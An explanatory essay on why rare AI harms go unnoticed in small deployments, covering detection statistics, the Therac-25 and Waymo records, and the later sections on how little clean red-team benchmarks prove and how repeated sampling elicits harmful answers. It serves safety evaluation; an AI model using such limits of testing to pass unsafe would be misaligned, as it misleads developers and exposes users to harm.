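# AI harms that show up only at scale, and why small deployments miss them

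## What makes a harm visible or invisible

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) systems become apparent only when someone counts them across a very large number of uses. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and answers dangerously in one of every 100,000, it gives about 100 dangerous answers a day, and the company that runs it can look for them in its logs. A clinic, a small firm or a service in a minority language may use a system with the same fault for years without encountering it. Whether anyone notices a harm therefore depends partly on things other than its severity, such as how often people use the system and who can see the combined results.

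Suppose 400 clinics each use the same AI tool 2,000 times a year, and the tool causes a serious error once in 20,000 uses. Across the clinics' 800,000 uses, about 40 patients a year come to harm. If one hospital injured 40 patients a year with one machine, somebody would open an inquiry. But a single clinic should expect only 0.1 cases a year, or one a decade. If the errors fall at random, about 362 clinics see no case in a given year, about 36 see exactly one, and about two see two or more. Nearly every clinic that sees a case therefore sees only one and, with nothing to compare it to, reasonably but wrongly attributes it to bad luck or somebody's mistake.

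The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model behind the tool. Each clinic is a *deployer*, an organisation that puts an AI system to use, often with a model bought or downloaded from a developer. A *deployment* is one system used by one organisation for one purpose, with its own users and records, so the example has one tool and 400 deployments. *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, which is 2,000 a year in each clinic and 800,000 in all. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, here one in 20,000. The *expected count* is the harm rate multiplied by exposure, which gives the average number of harmful events to expect. The harm rate is the same in each clinic as in the whole network, so the difference between the expected counts, 0.1 a year in a clinic and 40 in the network, comes entirely from exposure.

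A count of harmful events alone cannot show whether a system has become more dangerous or more widely used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. It also estimates that conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from roughly 4 million to 12 million. The harm rate therefore fell from about 60% to about 33%, even though the number of harmful conversations grew. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all other chatbots, and the paper's uncertainty model puts only 59% of its weight on the combination of growing use and a falling harm rate.

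Whether a harm is visible also depends on its *background rate*, which is how often the same outcome occurs when no AI system is involved. Most harms that an AI system can cause also happen without it. Vaccine safety offices have used this idea for years. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest*, a study from Ontario, explains that officials work out how many cases of a disease a population would have had anyway, and look further if the reports exceed that number. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated that among 10 million vaccinated people, 7.71 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, within six weeks by coincidence alone. Eight reports after such a campaign would therefore be no cause for alarm, though eighty would be.

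Suppose the tool's serious error is a missed case of sepsis, and the 400 clinics have a background rate of one missed case per 2,000 visits. Each clinic would then average 1 missed case a year without the tool and 1.1 with it, a difference too small for any one clinic to detect. Across the network, the expected total would be 400 a year without the tool and 440 with it. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 20 from year to year, so the extra 40 would stand out, though not by much.

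### Harms that only numbers reveal

The tool in the example causes rare severe events, which a clean record does little to rule out. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, was not an AI system, but its history is a well-documented case of this problem. By Leveson's count, it gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that one of the hospitals, in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its machine over two years before its first serious accident.

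A small increase in an already common outcome is hard to notice for a different reason. Every deployment has many cases, and none of them looks unusual. The nearest real counterpart to the 400 clinics is a trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025 and reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a tool that read their notes and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence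 interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, and neither result is distinguishable from no effect.

That is a good result for the tool, since it makes a large harm unlikely. In absolute terms, the researchers put the effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, with the best estimate on the side of benefit. At the unfavourable end of that range, one extra failure per 1,000 would mean 800 extra failures a year across the invented network's 800,000 uses, twenty times as many as the rare error causes. A single clinic with a 2% failure rate would see about 42 failures instead of 40, when chance alone moves such a count by about six. Even a careful trial with more than 9,000 patients could not quite exclude a harm of this size, so a clinic manager could not detect it from a spreadsheet.

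Rare harms were even harder for the trial to detect. Patients had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of equal safety, because the trial had too little *statistical power* (the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real) for rare events. Simulations suggested that detecting even modest differences in events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients, a number that one clinic in the invented network would need 50 years to see.

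Differences between groups can go unnoticed when the totals look normal. If a tool recommends too many scans for rich patients and too few for poor ones, the total number of scans may not change. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment that tested for such differences. Researchers gave nine large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic background. Across 1.7 million recommendations, the models proposed CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income ones. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) adds that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. The experiment used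 written cases in a laboratory, so it shows how the models behave but not how many patients have been harmed.

If an AI system recommends against a scan because a patient has a low income, neither the patient nor the doctor sees anything wrong, because many patients don't need a scan. To detect the problem, someone would have to know what the system would have recommended for the same patient with a higher income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this undermines a mechanism on which European discrimination law has long relied, in which the victim's suspicion starts the legal case. Prejudiced people tend to give signs that make victims suspicious. Without such signs from an algorithm, people may never learn that they were disadvantaged, which leaves them no basis for a claim.

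Some people do suspect harm and complain, and their complaints can help show that a group is at higher risk. The method in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Say a group makes up 10% of a lender's applicants and 17.5% of the people who report an unfair refusal, an overrepresentation by a factor of 1.75. The group may simply complain more readily, but if it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as applicants in general do, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. On real mortgage and vaccine data, the method picked out groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the data originally used to identify them. Its weak point is that the 1.25 is an assumption about how people behave, which the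 complaints alone cannot confirm.

### Why a harm goes unnoticed

In the 400 clinics, the obvious obstacle to noticing the harm is that each clinic sees too few cases. More use would solve that, at least in principle. A clinic that ran the tool 200,000 times a year instead of 2,000 would expect ten cases, and ten similar injuries are hard to attribute to chance. But wider use will not reveal every harm, because two other obstacles remain however many people use the system.

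One reason a harm can stay invisible, however large the deployment, is that nobody measures the outcome. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are an example. In the pilot that *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and formally rated only 356 of them (4.7%) for errors, even though the project's whole purpose was to find errors. Even less is known about what happens to the patients afterwards. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (2025) finds that evaluators have looked at the quality of the notes, ease of use and physician burnout, and calls the effect on tangible clinical outcomes a major unexamined area.

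Even people whose job is safety often cannot tell whether they have seen an AI error. In 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance in healthcare. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed to be wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey cannot give a harm rate, because it is too small and did not measure how much AI was used.

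One problem is that "wrong or misleading" leaves each respondent to decide what counts. Epidemiologists start from a *case definition*, a written rule for which events count as the harm they are tracking. A loose rule includes *false alarms*, cases flagged as harmful that are not, while a strict one misses real cases. Without a rule, people tend to assume that no recorded harm means no harm occurred, a mistake that Mengesha and colleagues list among the basic problems with raw counts.

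The other obstacle is that nobody brings the existing records together. In December 1985 a woman being treated on the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered the slotted trays in the machine, ruled out her chemotherapy, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they wrote to the manufacturer, AECL, it replied that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had "apparently been no other instances" of anything similar. Yet AECL had modified that same machine three months before the injury because of an overdose at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario. The Yakima staff settled on "cause unknown" and, according to Leveson and Turner, suspected the machine only after it overdosed a second patient at their hospital about a year later.

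After the first accident in Tyler, in March 1986, AECL also told the hospital's physicist that it knew of no overdoses. Three weeks later a second patient was overdosed, with the same operator and the same error message. The physicist and the operator then worked until they could reproduce the fault, which appeared when someone edited the treatment settings quickly. Two cases in one place were enough for them to find it without statistics. In the example of the 400 clinics, about two clinics a year would get that chance, each after a second patient was injured.

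Records of an AI tool's failures are more widely scattered than the Therac-25's were. The developer, a cloud provider and the clinic may each hold part of the evidence of a single failure, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in broader definitions, nearly did. They also ask whether one fault that injures people in many separate deployments is one incident or many. The 40 injured patients could be recorded as 40 unrelated mishaps or as one defect with 40 victims, and only the second description prompts anyone to fix the tool everywhere.

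*Pooling* means combining cases and exposure from several deployments to analyse them together. It would turn 400 uninformative records into a single informative one. Growth alone does not do this. If the vendor signs up another 400 clinics of the same size, the number of injured patients doubles to 80 a year, but each clinic still expects 0.1 a year.

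## How many uses it takes to detect a harm

A clinic that expects 0.1 cases of a harm a year will usually record none. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the harm rate could still be. If a system has run n times without causing the harm, the rate is probably below 3/n. After a year of 2,000 uses without an injury, 3/n is one in 667, so the clinic still cannot rule out that the tool injures one patient in 700.

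The derivation is short. Suppose every use has the same probability p of causing the harm, and what happens in one use has no bearing on the next. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Now look for the harm rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one case would have been more than 95%, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound.

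By the same equation, a deployment needs about 3/p uses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm. For a harm that happens once in 20,000 uses, that is about 60,000 uses. A clinic that uses an AI tool 2,000 times a year would need 30 years to reach that number, and no clinic will run the same version for that long.

| Uses | Highest harm rate a clean record leaves open | Expected cases of a 1-in-20,000 harm | Chance of at least one such case | Chance of at least one case of a 1-in-a-million harm |
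|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 | 1 | 63% | 2% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 3 | 95% | 6% |
| 800,000 | 1 in 267,000 | 40 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 333 million | 50,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that somebody recognises every case. If the staff recognise only one in ten, the upper bound rises to 30/n, and the clinic's clean year is compatible with an injury to one patient in 67.

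A clinic still can't estimate the harm rate precisely after its first case. Cook calculates in *First time seeing a rare event* that if an event has occurred once in N observations, a 95% interval for its probability runs from about 0.1/N to 4.7/N. A clinic with one injury in 2,000 uses would therefore estimate a harm rate between one in 20,000 and one in 425. Its best single estimate, one in 2,000, is ten times the true rate in the example, while clinics that have seen no injuries would estimate zero.

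### Harms with a background rate

If the same outcome also occurs without the AI system, a single case is not evidence of harm, and the clinic has to check whether it is seeing more cases than it would without the system. Let E be the number of cases expected from the background rate alone. Let R be the *rate ratio*, the rate with the system divided by the rate without it, so a doubling is R = 2 and a 10% rise is R = 1.1. The expected count with the system in use is R × E.

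Counts of unrelated events have a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their average, so a count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of about 10. The square root of the count is easier to work with because its standard deviation is about 1/2 whatever the average. If the average count is E without the extra harm and RE with it, the harm raises the square root from about √E to about √(RE), an increase of √E × (√R − 1).

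That gap has to be wide enough to guard against two mistakes. One is to conclude that the system does harm when the count is high by chance. Allowing this 5% of the time, in a test that looks only for increases, takes 1.645 standard deviations, which the formula calls z_a. The other mistake is to miss a real increase. Statistical power of 80% takes a further 0.842 standard deviations, z_b. Setting the gap equal to (z_a + z_b)/2 and solving for E gives

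E = (z_a + z_b)² / (4(√R − 1)²)

With these values, detecting a doubling requires about 9 expected background cases, a 50% rise about 31, and a 10% rise about 650. For small increases, the formula is close to 6.2/(R − 1)², so detecting an increase half the size requires about four times the exposure.

In the sepsis example, a clinic would expect one background case a year. It would need about nine years to detect a doubling of that rate and 650 years to detect a 10% rise. The 400 clinics together could detect the 10% rise in about 20 months.

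The formula is an approximation, but its results are reasonably close to exact calculations. In their textbook on cohort studies for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, Breslow and Day consider a group in which 20 deaths would be expected at ordinary mortality rates. At least 29 deaths would be needed for a significant excess at the 5% level. If the true death rate were 50% above normal, the average would be 30 deaths, and the chance of reaching 29 would be about 60%, compared with the formula's 64%.

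In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

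Ten years later, driverless cars have driven those miles, mostly while carrying passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

Passing the 275-million-mile mark is enough only if nobody has died. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet that killed 80% fewer people than human drivers would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

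For more common outcomes, the evidence is already strong. At the rate of human drivers, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death, but they were in three. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that US regulators require and lets outsiders download the data. An effect that large can be detected quickly, but a 10% difference in the same outcome would still be too small to detect.

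Road safety also has a century of records on how often things go wrong without AI, which most uses of AI lack. Even so, Kalra and Paddock warned that the death rate for human drivers is uncertain and keeps changing. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Their calculations, like the formula for E, treat the rate as known. A clinic that has never counted its missed sepsis cases would have to estimate its background rate as well, and would need more cases than the formula suggests.

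### Differences between groups

Comparing two groups of users takes a slightly different formula. If the harm rates are p1 and p2, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Either group might be worse off, so the test has to be two-sided, which raises z_a to 1.96. With 80% power, telling a 2% harm rate from a 4% one takes about 1,140 people per group, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

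Both comparisons involve a doubling, and in each the two groups together would produce about 70 harmful events. Detecting the doubling depends on the number of events, so the rarer harm requires 20 times as many people to produce enough of them.

A minority group within a large service is therefore, statistically, a small deployment. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a month and 0.2% of them are in one minority language, that is 2,000 conversations a month, as many as a clinic in the example has in a year. The other 998,000 provide precise information about how the chatbot treats everyone else, but none about how it treats speakers of that language.

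The large group helps a little, because its harm rate is no longer in doubt. But even with unlimited conversations in the majority language, telling a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take about 15,700 conversations in the minority language. That is two-thirds of the 23,500 needed with equal groups, and collecting them would take almost eight months. Waymo found the same limit when it recalculated one crash comparison with different amounts of human driving. Adding human miles beyond 100 million barely reduced the uncertainty, which came from the smaller number of crashes in Waymo's own fleet.

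In Atlanta, for example, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash, which the company's table lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have averaged only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

Small samples can also make a system look worse than it is. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. Waymo omits cities with too few miles from its charts, which is statistically sensible but means the public learns least about the smallest sites.

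Harm to a small group is even harder to detect from the total alone. If the minority-language users suffer a harm at ten times the rate of everyone else, the rate for the whole service rises by only 1.8%. By the formula for E, the company would need about 19,000 background cases to detect that increase from the total. It could detect the harm with far fewer by examining the minority-language conversations separately. If the background rate would produce an average of a third of a case in that group, two cases would already be suspicious, and a tenfold rate would produce at least two 84% of the time. So the large service often has enough data to find a severe harm to a small group, but only if someone thinks to examine that group separately.

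### False alarms

The calculations so far depend on being able to tell harmful events from harmless ones. No company's staff can read millions of conversations, so companies typically rely on an automatic detector, often another AI model. When a harm is rare, even an excellent detector can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A detector flags 99% of harmful conversations (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 99% of harmless ones unflagged (its *specificity*). In a million conversations, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 10,100 flagged conversations, of which roughly one in a hundred is harmful.

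The detector's error rate is the same as it would be for a common harm, but there are so many harmless conversations that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more false alarms than real detections. For half of the flags to be real, the specificity would have to be about 99.99%. Running a second detector of the same quality on the flagged conversations would leave 98 real cases and 100 false alarms, provided that it didn't make the same mistakes as the first. That assumption is optimistic if both detectors are AI models trained on similar data.

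False alarms also make trends harder to see. If the true harm rate doubles to two in 10,000, the number of flags rises from about 10,100 to about 10,200, an increase that chance alone could produce. A company that counted only raw flags would need about 6.5 million conversations to detect the doubling reliably, about 70 times as many as it would need with perfect identification. In that case 90,000 conversations would be enough, because the company would expect nine cases among them at the original rate.

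A large service can pay people to read the 10,100 flagged conversations and find the 99 real cases. The same detector is almost useless to a small service. A clinic with 2,000 conversations a year would get about 20 false alarms a year and could expect one real case every five years. Its staff would have seen about 100 false alarms by then and would have good reason to stop reading the flagged conversations.

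### Clustered cases and repeated tests

All of these calculations treat each use as independent of the others, but in practice cases cluster. Patients of the same doctor resemble one another, and a faulty update may produce many errors in one week. Ten cases with a common cause carry less information about the overall harm rate than ten unrelated ones.

The standard correction multiplies the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ (rho) is the correlation between members of the same cluster. Clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9, which raises the requirement from 1,140 people per group to about 2,170. Clusters of 25 with the same correlation give a design effect of 3.4 and raise it to nearly 3,900. Even small correlations matter when clusters are large. In the Kenyan trial, each clinical officer saw about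 90 patients, so a correlation of only 0.01 would have meant that its 9,347 patients provided as much information as about 4,900 independent ones.

When harms cluster, a clean record is more likely at any given harm rate, and therefore less reassuring. Clustering can also make harms easier to notice. If the clinics' 40 injuries a year came in ten clusters of four, most sites would have no injuries, but a few would have a pattern that is hard to miss.

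Running many tests also produces false alarms. A service that tracks ten kinds of harm in ten languages makes 100 comparisons. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it should expect about five apparent harms even when the system is causing none. Repeating a test over time has the same effect. A clinic that tests each new month's figures at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every 20 months.

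The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each one gets 0.05% instead of 5%, and z_a rises from 1.645 to 3.29. Detecting a doubling then takes about 25 background cases instead of 9, and detecting a 10% rise takes about 1,800 instead of 650. Telling a 2% harm rate from a 4% one takes about 2,700 people per group instead of 1,140. A large service can meet these requirements, but a small one can't, so it may do better to choose one or two outcomes in advance. Waymo similarly publishes its benchmarks first and tests an outcome only when a power calculation suggests that it has driven enough miles.

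### What a clean safety test can prove

The same arithmetic applies when developers test a model before release. In *red-teaming*, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, often with a fixed list of hostile prompts known as a *benchmark*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much it should change anyone's mind when no prompt succeeds.

Kaur compares an unsafe model with harm rate p to an acceptable one with, say, half that rate. If p is one in 1,000 and the benchmark has 520 prompts, the unsafe model would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time, and the acceptable one 77% of the time. A clean run therefore does little to show which kind of model was tested. Someone who began with even odds that the model was unsafe should still put the probability at about 44%.

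In general, a clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

which is close to e^(−np/2) when p is small. Cutting the odds by a factor of k therefore takes about 2 ln(k)/p clean prompts. This leads to a pair of theorems about the largest benchmark that anyone can afford, with N prompts. If the harm rate is above 2 ln(k)/N, a clean result on some affordable benchmark will cut the odds by a factor of k. If the harm rate is below that, no clean result will, however varied the prompts. With a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, the boundary for merely halving the odds is a harm rate of about one in 72,000.

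The number of clean prompts needed at four harm rates, from Kaur's calculations, is as follows.

| What the clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give the unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
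| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the rule of three again. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that its core dates from 1983. The table is useful because, before running a test, a developer can look up what a clean result would prove.

The boundary depends on the choice of comparison model and the maximum number of prompts. Comparing the unsafe model with a perfectly safe one, instead of one with half the harm rate, would lower the boundary by at most a factor of two. The limit of 100,000 prompts matters more. If a developer can generate and grade a million prompts automatically, the boundary falls to about one in 720,000, provided the extra prompts are different enough to count as new trials.

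Kaur then compares these requirements with eight widely used test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Keeping an unsafe model's chance of passing below 5% takes 299 prompts if the harm rate is one in 100, and seven of the eight suites have that many. None has enough for a rate of one in 1,000. A model with that rate would pass AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, 59% of the time and the largest suite 12% of the time. By the same formula, a model with the one-in-20,000 error rate from the clinics would pass the largest suite 90% of the time.

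Comparing two models is harder still. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the eight suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect that fall.

Kaur audited only the sizes of the eight suites, without running them, and assumed the same harm rates for all of them. The suites also measure different things, since one tests whether a model refuses harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The conclusion still holds because it depends on the number of prompts, and no plausible change in the assumptions would make 2,100 prompts enough to detect a one-in-10,000 harm.

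Kaur claims that, at a harm rate of one in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. But an unsafe model with that harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence that the model is the safer of the two models being compared, as Kaur notes later. The claim is therefore not a reason to discount isolated failures in general. At harm rates below about one in 750, one failure carries more evidence than a clean result. For the rare harms that small deployments miss, a single confirmed case is much stronger evidence than a long list of passes.

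The theorems also assume that the trials are approximately independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't. Benchmark writers tend to produce prompts from a modest number of templates, so a model that resists one prompt will probably resist others from the same template. If a benchmark consists of families of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a family, its 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

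When a test samples several responses to each prompt, counting the prompts that drew a harmful response doesn't show how often responses are harmful. In its documentation for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the harm rate that matters to them can't be calculated from the published figures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated responses as independent trials for convenience, and warns that any correlation between them would make the error margins too narrow.

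The harm rate depends on the test conditions as well as on the model. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to a single prompt at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. They found no harmful answers at the lower setting and four at the higher one. Finding no harmful answers at one setting is therefore only weak evidence that a deployment using another setting will produce none.

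A clean result is even weaker evidence if the test prompts look nothing like what users write. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries mostly came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still be close to what real attackers write. But without some reason to think the test resembles the deployment, a clean result puts no upper limit on the deployment's harm rate, however large the test is.

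More skilful testing can reduce the number of trials needed, and some methods for estimating rare failures need far fewer samples. Suppose an expert team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. The team's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Both percentages are invented for illustration, and to measure the first, a laboratory would have to try its testers on a model it knows to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

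## Estimating rare failures from small test sets

If a model passes 1,000 test prompts without a failure, its harm rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. A tester can learn more from the same prompts, because one pass doesn't show how likely the model is to fail on that prompt. A model that refuses a dangerous request may refuse it every time or comply once in 200 attempts, and a tester who sends the request once will usually record a pass either way.

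Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sending the prompt repeatedly. If 3 of 600 responses are harmful, the estimate is 0.5%. This measures how close the prompt comes to causing harm, rather than giving only a yes-or-no result.

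Repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that a single answer per request misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

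### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A large service receives far more prompts than a tester can try, and some will be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast how risky the riskiest prompt will be. With 1,000 test prompts, their procedure is as follows.

1. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
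2. Take the ten highest scores. The highest represents about one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth-highest about one in 100.
3. Plot the logarithms of these fractions against the scores and fit a straight line, ln(fraction of prompts scoring above s) = a·s + b, where a is negative.
4. For a deployment with n prompts, set the fraction to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives s = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−s)).

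The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the one that gives a straight line on this plot.

Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of p by the same proportion. Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability in the test is one in 10,000 and the highest is one in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and the forecast shrinks it by another quarter for each further tenfold increase.

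| Number of prompts | Base-10 logarithm of p | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 | test |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 178 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 | forecast |
| 1 million | −1.27 | 1 in 18 | forecast |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models, both before and after safety training.

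Forecasts of this maximum, called the *worst-query risk*, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. In a safety test, an underestimate is the worse mistake. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method tends to overestimate partly because the fractions it assigns to the top ten scores make the forecast too high on average, even when the line really is straight.

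However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. Nearly all of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, so they mattered little for any single prompt, but they matter more when many small risks add up.

A service's operator also needs to know how likely it is that at least one response will be harmful. If n prompts each get one response, and prompt i has probability pᵢ of getting a harmful one, that likelihood is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. Forecasts of this likelihood from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the baseline.

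For most of these results, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling any responses. But harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total, and searched them for telltale keywords. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right three times out of four about whether it would exceed 50%.

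### Prompts that the test set lacks

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that past usage or a small beta test could supply suitable prompts, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new purposes for it.

Even a random sample can be too small to include a rare kind of prompt. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The prediction fails if a much colder layer begins below the deepest measurement. If 0.2% of a chatbot's conversations are in a minority language, 100 randomly chosen prompts have an 82% chance of including none in that language. If the model is far less safe in that language, the top ten scores from a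 sample that missed it would give no warning.

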